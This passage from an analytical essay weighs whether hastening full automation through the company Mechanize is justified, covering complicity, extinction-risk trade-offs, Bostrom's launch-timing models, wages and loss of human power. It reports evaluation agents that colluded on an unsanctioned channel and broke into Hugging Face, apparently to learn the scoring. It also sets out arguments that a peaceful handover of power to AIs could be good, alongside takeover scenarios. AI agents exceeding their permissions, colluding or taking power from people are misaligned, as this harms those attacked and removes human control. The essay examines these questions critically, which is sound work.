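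Bernard Williams used a similar case to attack consequentialism itself in "A Critique of Utilitarianism" (1973). George is a chemist in poor health, with small children, who can't find work. An older colleague can get him a job researching chemical and biological weapons, which George opposes. If he refuses, the job will go to someone who will pursue the research more eagerly. A utilitarian should tell him to accept, since he would support his family and slow the research down. Williams thought that this reasoning treats George's deepest convictions as just another inconvenience, and that people have a special responsibility for what they themselves do. Living by one's convictions is part of what he called integrity.

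Glover answered Williams using another of Williams's examples, in which a traveler can save nineteen captives by shooting a twentieth. Glover could admire a man who was unable to shoot, but thought that a man who refused in order to protect his integrity would be putting his own purity ahead of nineteen lives. This reply is strong when refusing makes things much worse, but weaker against an engineer who turns down a job at Mechanize, because nobody obviously dies as a result.

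George opposes the work he is offered, but the founders don't oppose full automation, so Williams's objection doesn't apply to them. It may apply to engineers who join with serious doubts. George's most persuasive reason to take the job is that he would do less damage than his replacement. The founders can't give that reason, because they set out to move faster than everyone else.

Other philosophers ask whether a person is complicit in what others do. A getaway driver is still complicit even if the gang had a second driver ready. If two people shoot a man at the same moment and either bullet would have killed him, neither made a difference to whether he died, but both helped to kill him. Katz applies this distinction between contributing to a harm and making a difference to it in an article on consumers, which builds on Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin's book *On Complicity and Compromise*.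 Katz argues that a person who buys from a company that does wrong can contribute to the wrong, even if the company would have done it without that sale. But Katz doubts that shoppers also join in the wrong, since buying something is hardly a joint action. Mechanize's engineers come closer to joining in, because they make what developers use to train agents and the company openly shares the goal of full automation.

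So the excuse works best on a purely consequentialist view, and only for people who make no difference even counting side effects. The founders can't be among them, because they claim to be speeding things up. On views that give weight to integrity or complicity, being replaceable may reduce a person's blame but doesn't remove it. Drago goes further and compares blaming incentives to saying that one was only following orders. That comparison assumes that hastening automation is wrong, which the founders deny. If they are right, they don't need an excuse. An engineer who expects full automation to go badly does need one, but inevitability would mean only that it would have gone badly without her too.

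## What earlier arrival would be worth

Even if full automation is inevitable, we have a reason to hasten it only if arriving earlier is better. Barnett and his co-founders gave this premise a few sentences in their October 2025 essay. Barnett defended it at greater length in an online post in January 2026.

### Barnett's case for speed

Barnett expects AI to bring faster medical progress, much greater prosperity and a wider variety of products to billions of people now alive. He focuses on people now alive because he thinks nobody can predict what speeding up AI would do over millions or billions of years. Housing policy experts have plenty of data and still disagree about what a policy will do over the next twenty or thirty years. Almost nobody would support a devastating war because someone calculated that it would benefit humanity over the next billion years.

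This is a good reason to ignore detailed forecasts of the distant future, but it doesn't remove the risk of extinction, which could happen within the lifetimes of people alive today. Barnett accepts that, but he thinks AI is very unlikely to cause human extinction and that delay would barely reduce the chance. AI models have become better at doing what users want and following safety guidelines, and he sees no evidence that they are only pretending.

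He also points out that most extinction scenarios assume extremely capable AI. If AI could invent molecular machines that kill everyone, it could also use such machines to cure aging. That seems right, but it limits how he can argue that the danger is small. An AI too weak to kill everyone may also be too weak to cure aging, so he has to expect AI that could do both but will reliably only cure aging.

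Finally, Barnett favors letting people innovate by default. He doubts that humanity would have been better off in the long run if Britain had industrialized much more cautiously. But the steam engine could not have wiped out humanity, so its history is a poor guide to how cautious to be with a technology that could.

### Counting lives

Barnett would accept a one-year delay that lowered the probability of extinction by ten percentage points, but he would reject a ten-year delay that lowered it by one point, because nearly a billion people whom AI might have saved would die in the meantime.

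Counting deaths is one way to check these trade-offs. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) puts the current number at 170,000 a day, or about 62 million a year. Suppose that AI, when it arrived, would either kill all eight billion people or end all deaths immediately. Suppose also that every death counts equally and that people not yet born don't count.

| Delay | Fall in extinction risk | Deaths during the delay | Expected deaths avoided |
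|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 10 percentage points | 62 million | 800 million |
| 10 years | 1 percentage point | 620 million | 80 million |

Barnett is right about both cases on these assumptions. A year of delay breaks even if it lowers the risk of extinction by about 0.8 percentage points. If Mechanize brought full automation forward by four days, as in the rough estimate above, it would save 680,000 lives, but raising the risk of extinction by 1 in 12,000 would cancel the gain.

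The assumptions favor speed, though. AI would not end all deaths on the day it arrived, because new treatments need trials, factories and clinics, as Barnett's own example of the MRI scanner suggests. Most people who die in a given year are also old. If AI cured diseases but didn't stop aging, the people it saved might gain ten years each, while the average person would lose about 40 years if humanity went extinct. People would then lose 6.2 billion years of life to a ten-year delay, and a one-percentage-point fall in extinction risk would save 3.2 billion. Barnett would still be right to reject the delay, but the loss would be about twice the gain instead of eight times. If AI could prevent only half of the deaths, the loss and the gain would be about equal.

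So the case for speed depends heavily on whether AI can stop aging, and on how much safer a year's delay would make it.

### Whether safety comes from use

Barnett thinks a delay would do little for safety. He argues that planes, cars, elevators and anesthesia became safer because people used them widely, saw what went wrong and fixed it in later versions. He gives much less credit to abstract thinking and small laboratory experiments, and expects that halting AI would mostly interrupt this learning.

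This is largely true of the technologies he names, but pauses were sometimes part of the process. After two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX killed 346 people, US regulators grounded the plane for 20 months while Boeing corrected the design. Engineers could also learn from those crashes because the damage was limited, whereas an accident that killed everyone would leave nobody to learn from it.

Learning from use also takes time. If developers replace their models every few months, people have less time to find the faults in each one. Barnett's examples therefore support gradual deployment more than acceleration.

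Events in 2026 only partly fit Barnett's view. In July, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be finding out how the scoring worked. OpenAI probably couldn't have learned this through abstract reasoning about AI, which supports Barnett, but it did so through a test rather than wide public use. Barnett's evidence of good behavior came from ordinary conversations with users, and the break-in suggests that such behavior may not carry over to large groups of agents working on their own.

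Some faults would also be hard to fix after release, because nobody can withdraw a model that thousands of people have downloaded.

All this makes it harder to assume that a year's delay would reduce the risk of extinction by close to zero, though it doesn't establish how large the reduction would be.

### People who don't exist yet

The count of lives above is based on a person-affecting view, which considers the interests of people who exist now but not of those who might exist later. An impersonal view also considers possible future people and can lead to a very different conclusion.

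The best-known argument of this kind is Bostrom's "Astronomical Waste" (2003). He estimated that if humanity spread to other galaxies, the future could contain far more than 10^23 human lives, or over ten trillion for each person now alive. Every year of delay wastes some of this potential, but Bostrom concluded that reducing existential risk matters more than speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of ten million years would lose less than 1% of the potential value, while extinction would lose all of it. He thought reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years.

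Barnett objects that this reasoning works for an asteroid but not for AI. A large enough asteroid could leave Earth without any intelligent life. AI systems that killed everyone would still exist, and they could build a civilization and settle other galaxies. Barnett says this would be an absolute disaster for the eight billion people who died, but he thinks it would replace humanity rather than destroy the whole future. He thinks people who disagree are mostly favoring their own species.

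They could reply that the AIs might not be conscious, in which case nobody would enjoy the civilization the AIs built. Barnett sees no reason why a computer couldn't be conscious. They could also reply that AIs might pursue goals with no moral value, but he answers that AIs might just as well create more value than people would, and that one should suspend judgment until there is better evidence.

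Uncertainty supports his argument less than he suggests. Suppose there is a 50% chance that an AI civilization would be worth as much as a human one and a 50% chance that it would be worth nothing. Replacing humanity would then destroy half of the expected value, which is far more than eight billion lives. The expected loss disappears only if the chance that AIs would do better offsets the chance that they would do worse.

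Barnett has another objection that doesn't depend on what AIs are like. He says that if every possible person counts equally, the people alive today count for almost nothing. Many would agree that a moral theory shouldn't treat living people this way, but a theory can give them extra weight and still give future people some.

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt questioned the value of speed in an online exchange with Barnett. He estimated that bringing AI forward by a year would increase the cosmic resources within reach by about one part in ten billion. He argued that someone who cares mainly about the distant future can therefore ignore this direct gain and should look at indirect effects, such as whether people keep control of AI. He thought these effects favored some delay.

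The direct gain is one part in ten billion of 10^23 lives, which is still ten trillion lives and is tiny only compared with the whole future. But on an impersonal view that comparison is what matters, so a year's delay would be worth it if it reduced the chance of losing that future by more than one in ten billion.

Barnett answered that the indirect effects might wash out, so that nothing people do now would make a predictable difference in a billion years. He also thought it unfair to compare the short-term effects of speed with the long-term effects of safety work, since speed could have long-term effects too, such as making a large future population more likely. Another participant suggested that the first generation to create AGI would have far more influence on the distant future than the millionth generation. This is a plausible way for present choices to have lasting effects, but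 it doesn't show that a generation that moved more slowly would choose better. Greenblatt agreed that nobody in the exchange had compared the long-term effects in detail.

### Bostrom's surgery

In 2026 Bostrom took up the question again, this time from a person-affecting view. He compared building superintelligence to a dangerous operation on a patient with severe heart disease, who may die on the operating table but will probably die soon without the operation. He rejected the more common comparison to Russian roulette.

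His first model compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. People now alive can expect to live about 40 more years on average. Healthy 20-year-olds in rich countries have roughly a 0.07% chance of dying each year. If superintelligence let everyone keep that chance for good, the average person would live another 1/0.0007, or about 1,400, years. Let *x* be the probability that the launch kills everyone at once. Launching increases life expectancy if

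(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which means that *x* must be below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%.

Almost all of this tolerance for risk comes from the 1,400-year life expectancy. If superintelligence raised life expectancy only from 40 to 60 years, the limit would be 33%. If it also made each year of life twice as good, the limit would be 67%.

The 97% is a limit, not a recommendation. A patient who would prefer a dangerous operation to none may still want to wait for a better surgeon.

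### How long to wait

Bostrom's second model allows for waiting. Let *m*₀ be the yearly death rate before superintelligence (1/40) and *m*₁ the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400). The risk that a launch kills everyone starts at *p*₀ and falls as safety research progresses, so that after *t* years it is *p*₀e^(−*rt*). The constant *r* measures how fast it falls. Expected years of life are then

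E(*t*) = (1 − e^(−*m*₀*t*)) / *m*₀ + e^(−*m*₀*t*) × (1 − *p*₀e^(−*rt*)) / *m*₁

The first term is the life people can expect before the launch. The second is the chance of living until the launch, times the chance that it goes well, times the 1,400 years that follow. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best time to launch, which is when the risk has fallen to

*p* = (*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r*)

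Until then, another year of research lowers the risk of a fatal launch enough to outweigh the deaths during that year.

| Share of the remaining risk removed each year | Launch when risk falls to | Best wait if risk starts at 5% | At 20% | At 50% | At 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | 19% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
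| 90% | 1.0% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Long waits make sense only when the risk starts high and safety research makes moderate or slow progress. If progress is very slow, waiting rarely lowers the risk enough to justify the deaths that occur in the meantime, and a short wait is enough when progress is very fast.

But the model greatly overstates how many people would die during a short wait. A yearly death rate of 1/40 would mean 200 million deaths a year among eight billion people, over three times as many as actually die. Bostrom treats everyone as equally likely to die each year, but most people now alive are young enough to have a good chance of surviving the next decade or two. With the actual death rate of about 0.8%, a risk that starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year would justify waiting about 11 years instead of eight months. The true figure is somewhat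 lower because the death rate of people now alive will rise as they get older, but the correction is still large enough to justify a long delay instead of hurrying.

The result also depends on values that have nothing to do with AI. For a risk that starts at 50% and falls by 1% a year, the best wait in the table is zero. If people value each later year of life 3% less than the one before, the best wait becomes 29 years, because distant centuries then count for little. If life after the launch is also twice as good, the best wait returns to zero. Few people would bet their lives on a coin toss to double the time they have left, so Bostrom also tries giving extra years less weight the longer a life already is. The best wait is then 4.4 years.

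People also differ in how long they can wait. An early launch may be a sick 80-year-old's only chance of a longer life, while a healthy ten-year-old could wait decades for a safer one. Bostrom notes that old, sick and poor people generally have more to gain from an early launch and less to lose, so a policy that gives priority to the worst off would favor speed. Someone who thinks that 70 years is a full life and that more adds little would conclude the opposite, but Bostrom rejects that view.

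### Swift to harbor, slow to berth

Bostrom's later models divide the wait into the time before anyone can build AGI and a deliberate pause between building it and using it widely. He assumes safety research goes fastest just after AGI exists, because researchers can study the real system and use it in their work. Erdil made a similar assumption when he doubted that researchers would learn much by pausing AI now.

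In one scenario, AGI is five years away and safety research removes 5% of the remaining risk each year until then. Once AGI exists, researchers remove risk at a rate of 70% a year for about four months, then 25% a year for a year, and more slowly after that. If the risk starts at 50%, the best pause after AGI arrives is 1.3 years. That pause cuts the risk by 48%, compared with 23% for the five years of research beforehand. If someone could also make AGI arrive sooner, the best plan would be to build it at once and then pause for the same 1.3 years, which Bostrom sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

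This is the best support for acceleration in his paper, but unless the risk is very low to begin with, it depends on a developer pausing between building AGI and releasing it. A developer that hurried to build AGI and released it without a pause would save people who would otherwise have died during the five years, but it would lose the rapid safety progress that the pause allows. Bostrom tries seven starting risks in this scenario, and hurrying without a pause is the best plan only when the risk is 1%. He observes that the leading developers are at most a few months apart, so none of them could pause for 1.3 years without losing its lead. Hurrying isn't always worthwhile even with a pause, because if the risk in the same scenario starts at 80%, the best plan is to let the five years pass and then wait another 2.2 years. All of these rates of progress are also assumptions, since nobody has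 studied the safety of a system that doesn't exist.

Medical progress without AGI would also change the results. If people's yearly death rate fell to 1/1,400 as soon as AGI became possible, the best pause for a system available today with a 50% risk would grow from 1.3 to 6.3 years. Bostrom admits that such progress could greatly lengthen the best delay, but one reader complained that he never estimates how likely it is. The complaint seems fair, because a treatment that slowed aging would weaken the main reason for hurrying.

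Bostrom warns that his models don't imply any particular policy, partly because nobody can simply choose the date. A badly designed pause could push AI development into secret military projects or become a permanent ban. It could also come too early, seem pointless, and leave people unwilling to pause when it mattered. These dangers are real, but the models also leave out dangers of rushing. Critics mentioned outcomes worse than death, such as a small group using AI to rule everyone else forever.

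### Consent and what people want

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects that Bostrom doesn't mention consent. He concedes that requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, but he thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone builds superintelligence. Bostrom's comparison with surgery strengthens this objection, since a surgeon needs the patient's permission. Bostrom answered a similar criticism in an online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, saying that one can help a patient weigh an operation without deciding who should have the final say. That is a reasonable defense of the paper, but it doesn't justify a company building superintelligence without asking people first.

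A supporter of speed could answer that people who died during a pause wouldn't have consented to it either. That shows why neither pausing nor going ahead can require consent from everyone affected, but it doesn't show that developers may choose for everyone.

Häggström also thinks Bostrom has misjudged what people want. He doubts that an average person would accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 in exchange for living to 1,000. This is a guess, and some people with a fatal illness would surely accept that risk. But most people seem to care about more than how long and how pleasantly they live. Many want their grandchildren to have children, for instance, and Häggström cares about future generations, whom Bostrom's calculations leave out. Bostrom does consider people's concern for their families, but only for relatives already alive.

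It is hard to say how much people care about those who will live long after them. One side in the online discussion pointed to falling birth rates and to a survey by Stefan Schubert and colleagues, in which people who were asked directly did not find human extinction uniquely bad. The other side noted that governments plan to keep nuclear waste buried for centuries, and thought almost any politician would be horrified if everyone became infertile, even if those already alive would be happy. The survey does little to support the case for speed, because people can think extinction is no worse than other great disasters and still refuse to risk it for a longer life.

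Häggström suspects that Bostrom's restriction to existing people is a "deniability clause" that lets Bostrom disown the conclusion when anyone objects to it. Bostrom did say he wouldn't argue that the person-affecting view is correct, and that he sees it as one component of a more plausible view. If it is one component, the models provide one reason for speed, to be weighed against the interests of future people and the wishes of those now alive.

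### Bringing the end forward too

The philosopher Toby Ord has found a gap in the general case for faster progress. His *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory* represents the value of humanity's future as the area under a curve that shows how good things are at each moment. In Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), he asks how this area would change if all progress came a year earlier.

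The value of earlier arrival depends on what ends humanity. Suppose that humanity has ten years left and that life gets steadily better, with a value of 1 in the first year, 2 in the second and so on up to 10. The total is 55. Now suppose that progress comes a year sooner, so that the first year has a value of 2. If the end comes on a fixed date, as with an asteroid strike, people still get ten years. The values run from 2 to 11, and the total rises to 65. But if progress itself causes the end, say through a weapon that somebody invents in the tenth year, the end comes a year sooner too. The values run from 2 to 10, and the total falls to 54, because people lose the original first year and gain nothing to replace it. Ord compares this to skipping a good early track on an album that keeps getting better.

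Ord thinks either kind of end is plausible, and he doesn't claim that faster progress is bad. In his view, past improvements in people's lives don't show whether progress will also bring the end closer. He also points out that people can speed up some kinds of progress without others. If faster progress in everything would do harm but faster progress in institutions would do good, then speeding up everything except institutions is likely to be even worse. Mechanize advances AI without advancing the laws and safety research that might make it less dangerous.

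For people now alive, aging is much like the asteroid. It will kill them at about the same age whether or not AI progress speeds up, unless a cure arrives first. The person-affecting case for speed is therefore strong if AI is safe. But if AI kills everyone soon after it arrives, speeding it up makes people now alive die sooner.

Premise 4 makes Ord's argument particularly awkward for the founders. If one's own choice affects only the date, then hastening AI makes the whole future happen earlier without changing its course, which is the case Ord describes. Any catastrophe that AI would cause would therefore come sooner too. The founders could reply that AI will not cause a catastrophe, but inevitability gives them no reason to think so.

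## Who would share the gains

Earlier arrival is worth little to someone who gets none of the benefits. Most people live mainly on wages, their own or a relative's. In *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, Barnett (2025) gave a 1 in 3 chance that human wages would fall below subsistence (the minimum a person needs to stay alive) within 20 years, and a 2 in 3 chance within 100. He and his co-founders announced Mechanize three months later. His estimates were of wages rather than welfare, since people could have other income.

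### Why wages might fall

In a competitive market, employers pay about as much for an hour of work as that hour adds to output. That amount depends on what the worker has to work with. A delivery firm with one truck gains a lot from its first driver and very little from its fifth.

Barnett uses a standard formula in which output (*Y*) depends on technology (*A*), labor (*L*), capital such as machines and buildings (*K*), and land (*W*):

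*Y* = *A* × *L*^*a* × *K*^*b* × *W*^*c*

The exponents are positive and add up to 1. The wage is the extra output from one more unit of labor:

wage = *a* × *A* × *L*^(*a* − 1) × *K*^*b* × *W*^*c*

Since *a* is less than 1, the wage falls as labor grows, unless something else grows too. If AI can replace people in every task, each AI worker adds to *L* just as a person would. Suppose, for illustration, that *a* is 0.6, *b* is 0.3 and *c* is 0.1, and that the amount of land stays the same.

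| What grows | Wage compared with before | Total output compared with before |
|---|---|---|
| Labor 100 times | 0.16 | 16 |
| Labor 100 times, capital 10 times | 0.32 | 32 |
| Labor and capital 100 times | 0.63 | 63 |
| Labor and capital 100 times, technology 2 times | 1.26 | 126 |
| Labor and capital 10,000 times, technology 2 times | 0.80 | 8,000 |

The first row shows Barnett's short-run worry. Companies can add AI workers as fast as they can make computers, and the world's computing power doubles every few years, while doubling the US railroad network would take far longer. In the long run AI could build railroads and factories too, but nobody can make more land, so wages still fall in the third row. Scarce farmland kept most people close to subsistence in the same way before the Industrial Revolution.

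In the past, wages couldn't stay below subsistence, because workers would starve and the survivors could charge more for their labor. AI would remove that floor, because the lowest possible wage would become the cost of running an AI worker, which might need less energy than a person. Landowners might also earn more from using their land for computers than for crops, so food could become more expensive as wages fell.

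Several things could offset this. AGI could speed up technological progress and the construction of physical capital. Governments could protect some jobs, customers might prefer people, and firms might not initially trust AI with management. Barnett expects these to keep wages up for many years, which is why his 20-year estimate is only 1 in 3. He is more pessimistic about the long run because technology can't improve forever. Even 1% growth a year would make the economy about 10^129 times as productive after 30,000 years, which is hardly physically possible. But that limit could be thousands of years away, so a forecast for the next hundred years also requires AI either to bring the limit much closer or to multiply much faster than technology improves.

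*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) models an economy in which wages move toward the cost of the computing power that could do the same work. Average wages still end up higher than before AGI, but their share of all income shrinks toward zero. Output eventually grows in proportion to computing power and labor, so adding AI workers doesn't reduce what each one produces, whereas it does with the fixed amount of land Barnett assumes. How far wages fall therefore depends heavily on whether land and energy run short.

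Some people reply that humans will always have a comparative advantage in something, meaning a task where their disadvantage relative to AI is smallest. Barnett accepts this but points out that it guarantees only that trade benefits both sides. If an AI can do an hour of human work for ten cents, an employer who cares only about cost won't pay a person more than that to do it.

### Living without wages

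Mechanize bases its answer on the table's last column. In the third row, output grows 63-fold while wages fall by more than a third. People supply only a hundredth of the labor, so their wages make up 0.6% of all income, and the rest goes to whoever owns the AI, the capital and the land. In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argue that people will receive enough of this wealth through investments and government payments to live far better than they do now.

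The founders offer child labor as a precedent. Poor families once needed their children's earnings. Machines made the families richer, so they stopped sending children to work, and countries then outlawed child labor and built schools. The founders expect adult work to decline in the same way. They also point out that public social spending in developed countries has grown from less than 10% of GDP in the early twentieth century to between 15% and 35%.

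The founders' example of a leisured society is Qatar. Migrants make up about 94% of its workforce, but most welfare benefits go only to citizens, who have a minimum pension of over $5,700 a month and can retire at 50. After full automation, machines would fill the migrants' role for all of humanity. The founders calculate that if US output grew tenfold and tax revenue grew in proportion, the government could lower the retirement age to 18 and pay adults over $150,000 a year on average.

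The weak step in the argument is tax revenue. Income and payroll taxes provide more than 80% of US federal revenue, and most of that comes from wages. If wages collapsed, revenue would not keep up with output unless Congress moved most taxation onto profits, land or AI. In his talk *The Economics of Transformative AI*, the economist Anton Korinek similarly says that the whole tax system is based on the assumption that labor income exists. Korinek (2022) had already argued that if wages fall sharply, avoiding mass misery will require either government benefits or widespread ownership of capital.

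Qatar is also a worrying example for anyone who isn't a citizen of a wealthy country. A Bangladeshi builder in Doha has little claim on Qatar's wealth, and his family in Bangladesh has none. The founders accept that people without capital might starve after full automation. They consider this risk small "at least for citizens of high-income democracies", but fewer than one in five people live in such countries.

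Trammell and Patel (2025) argue in *Capital in the 22nd Century* that poorer countries could also lose their main way of catching up. Countries such as South Korea and China grew richer partly by offering investors cheap labor, which nobody would need if machines were cheaper. They also expect inequality to keep growing everywhere. In the past, as investors accumulated machines, they competed for a limited number of workers, which raised wages. Machines that need no workers would remove this check on inequality. Much of the new wealth is also in private AI companies, whose shares ordinary savers can't buy. Dwarkesh Patel is an investor in Mechanize, so at least one of the company's backers shares this worry.

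Everyone could be comfortable even if inequality grows. Scott Alexander suggests in *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* that a very rich world might need only a tiny amount of redistribution, plus charity. If world output grew tenfold and governments shared 1% of it equally, each person would get about $1,400 a year, or almost $4 a day. That would roughly end extreme poverty at today's prices, though not if competition for land made food much more expensive. But Alexander also expects cheap AI labor to weaken one of the main forces that make countries serve their citizens, so governments might not share even 1%.

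### States that don't need their people

The founders think governments will share the wealth because governments already share a lot. They argue that if the rich controlled politics, progressive taxes would have disappeared long ago. Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, give a different explanation of why powerful institutions look after ordinary people. Healthy, educated workers bring in taxes and profits, and voters or rebels can remove a government that neglects people. AI could end the need for workers and make governments harder to remove. Drago and Laine call this the intelligence curse, after the resource curse, the tendency of many countries with oil or minerals to have poor citizens and bad governments.

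The growth of social spending fits both explanations, because governments needed workers and soldiers throughout that period. A good reply for the founders, though they don't put it in these terms, is that pensioners receive much of the money and most no longer work. This suggests that votes can be enough to secure a share. Drago and Laine could answer that pensioners earned their claims while working, and that their working children would object if the payments stopped.

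Drago and Laine's main evidence comes from rentier states, which are funded largely by natural resources rather than by taxes on their citizens. Some of this evidence is weak. The Democratic Republic of Congo has over $24 trillion in minerals, and 73.5% of its people lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024. But those minerals are still in the ground, and the country has suffered long wars, so its poverty is little evidence of the effect of resource income.

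Drago and Laine quote a more useful comparison by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Oman and Equatorial Guinea both had autocratic rulers and similar resource income, slightly over $8,000 per person a year between 1995 and 2014. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 deaths per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109, and most people stayed extremely poor while the president's circle kept the money. So resource wealth doesn't determine how a government treats its people.

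Eibl and Hertog think rulers build welfare states when they fear a revolt, and they find that this explains the welfare states of most Gulf monarchies. If it also explains Qatar's, the founders' favorite example, then the benefits there depend on a threat that AI could remove. Drago and Laine expect surveillance and cheap autonomous drones to make uprisings much easier to stop, and a ruler who no longer feared an uprising could take the benefits back.

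Norway is the best example in the founders' favor. Its oil fund holds over $1.7 trillion, or more than $300,000 per person. Norway was already a stable democracy with an honest civil service when it found oil. A 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, which Drago and Laine also cite, found that most states became less democratic after discovering oil, but that those with fairly strong democracies did not. Frankel (2026), in *Is the US Falling Victim to the Resource Curse*, adds that the experience of the United States, Australia, Chile and Norway does not support the idea that oil and gas necessarily crowd out manufacturing. But that is an objection to the economic version of the resource curse, and the intelligence curse is a version of the political one.

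This evidence supports the founders' optimism about rich democracies and Drago and Laine's pessimism about autocracies. But it is an imperfect test, because no democracy has ever had to survive after its citizens' work became worthless. Even in Norway, oil provides only about 30% of government revenue, and citizens still pay income tax, staff the hospitals and serve in the army.

### Gradual disempowerment

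*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) applies similar reasoning to the economy and culture as well as the state. It argues that people influence these systems deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, but also because the systems can't run without them. A government, for example, needs officials and soldiers to carry out its orders, and some may refuse. As AI takes over these roles, both kinds of influence weaken, even if no AI tries to seize power and each one does what its owner asks.

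"Gradual Disempowerment" distinguishes two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people stay rich or become richer but control a shrinking share of the economy. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs, perhaps because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy.

The founders' main answer is redistribution, which might solve the economic problem but create a political one. A government that taxes workers depends on them. If it instead taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, it no longer needs the people it pays, but they depend on its support. Kulveit and colleagues describe this as shifting the burden from the economy to the state.

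One critic of the founders thinks this puts too much weight on labor. Powerful people needed peasants' labor for most of history and still treated them badly. The critic argues that ordinary people gained power when firearms made mass armies worth having, and will lose it when AI weapons make those armies useless. Kulveit replied that one form of power can usually be used to gain another, since a state that doesn't need its citizens' taxes can hire mercenaries to control them. The disagreement hardly matters for the founders' plan, because full automation would replace soldiers along with all other paid workers.

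*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI while people gradually lose influence. People who are losing their jobs might vote to interrupt that progress while they still can. But Kulveit and colleagues expect AI companies to use their growing wealth to influence politics and public opinion before that happens. Which happens first could depend on how fast jobs disappear.

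### Peaceful and violent loss of control

In the discussion of a post in *Jan Kulveit's Shortform*, Barnett distinguished violent disempowerment of humans, in which AIs take power by force, from peaceful disempowerment, in which people hand it over through legal and economic processes. He considers violent disempowerment wrong but unlikely. He thinks peaceful disempowerment would probably be good, or at least neutral, and hopes his work will help bring it about.

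His reasons are partly moral. He doesn't think a sophisticated mind deserves less freedom because it runs on a computer. Parents let their children grow up and become powerful, and he would eventually give a similar freedom to AIs with complex preferences. He also thinks people could lose their dominance without becoming worse off. Many European aristocrats grew richer during the Industrial Revolution by investing in industry, even though their class lost much of its power.

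One reader found a problem with this comparison. The aristocracy lost ground because other people earned wages and built up wealth. But if anyone can copy AIs, competition would push AIs' wages down to the cost of running them, by the same logic Barnett applies to people. AIs would then have little to save, and most wealth would stay with the humans who owned them. This makes a peaceful transfer of wealth to AIs less likely and rule by a small group of owners more likely.

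Other critics asked about lawful harm. For example, AIs might buy farmland and use it for something else until many people couldn't afford to eat. Barnett answered that mass destitution would be bad whoever caused it, but that there would be so much wealth that providing for everyone would be easy. His article on wages describes AI pushing up the price of land until a person can't earn enough to buy food. Both sides therefore accept that lawful competition could leave people unable to live by working, but they disagree about whether somebody else would support them. Barnett is probably right that it would be easy, but hundreds of millions of people go hungry today even though the world grows enough food for everyone.

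It is also unclear whose agreement makes a transfer voluntary. If a landlord sells a farm to a data center company, the landlord and the company have agreed to the sale, but the tenants and the people who ate the crops have not.

A peaceful transfer of power could also make a violent one easier by leaving people with no way to protect themselves later. In 2023 Barnett described what he saw as the most likely route to disaster. People retire and peacefully give AIs the real power, keeping only the titles. The AIs' values slowly drift, and eventually they stop listening to people, who lose all control or die out. In 2025 he said this was still his best guess about how things could go wrong.

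### What more time would change

These harms count against hastening full automation only to the extent that a later or slower arrival would reduce them. For wages, the speed of the change matters more than its date. In the example above, a hundredfold increase in labor cuts wages by 84% if capital stays the same, but by only 37% if capital also grows a hundredfold. Mechanize speeds up the supply of AI workers without speeding up the construction of railroads and factories, so it could make the initial fall in wages steeper. If scarce land eventually pushes wages down, a delay would only postpone that part of the loss.

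Spreading ownership takes time. Norway took about 30 years to build its sovereign wealth fund. A government that wanted every citizen to own part of the AI industry would pay less for the shares if it bought them before investors expected full automation soon. But if automation were delayed and governments did nothing, ownership could become more concentrated, because current owners would have more time to buy up the rest.

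Tax law is quicker to change, but workers can strike for a new tax on AI profits only while employers still need them. Korinek expects automation to raise wages until it passes some threshold, after which they suddenly collapse. Workers might therefore see little reason to strike while their bargaining power is greatest. A slower approach to the threshold would give them more time to recognize the need for the tax.

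Poor countries have the clearest reason to want a delay, if Trammell and Patel are right about catch-up growth. A country whose income per person grows 5% a year is 63% richer after a decade. It would reach full automation with more savings, better infrastructure and a stronger government. But it would also wait longer for cheap AI doctors and teachers, which may be worth more to people who have few human ones.

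A delay would help address peaceful disempowerment if voters used it to decide which powers people should keep, such as command of the army or the right to own farmland. Barnett would see less value in this, because he doesn't object to a peaceful transfer.

Waiting is less likely to prevent the intelligence curse. States would lose their incentive to invest in people whenever full automation came, and a later government could repeal any law an earlier one had passed. The findings on oil suggest that the strength of a country's democracy beforehand makes a large difference, so extra time helps if people use it to strengthen their institutions. But Drago and Laine note that in 2024 freedom declined worldwide for the nineteenth year in a row. If that continues, a country that waits ten years to automate fully may have a worse government when it does.

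## How acceleration affects the race between developers

A country that delays full automation to prepare for it may worry that other countries will use the time to get ahead. Barnett and colleagues expect any country that refuses AI to soon fall far behind, and companies have a similar fear of their competitors. Race dynamics are the pressure on rivals to move faster and spend less on safety because others might get there first. Critics say that advocates of acceleration add to this pressure and then cite it as a reason to accelerate.

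The criticism clearly applies to a supplier like Mechanize. Once one developer trains its agents in better environments, the others have to find similar ones or fall behind. The founders can answer that other suppliers would create the same pressure, but being replaceable reduces their contribution without eliminating it.

### How quickly a country would fall behind

Erdil and Besiroglu told Patel that they expected AI to raise economic growth from about 3% a year to 30%. If two countries started with equal economies and only one adopted AI, the other's economy would be about 21% smaller than the adopter's after one year and 90% smaller after ten. If their forecast is right, a country that refused AI for a decade would fall far behind, as they argue, but one that waited a year would lose much less.

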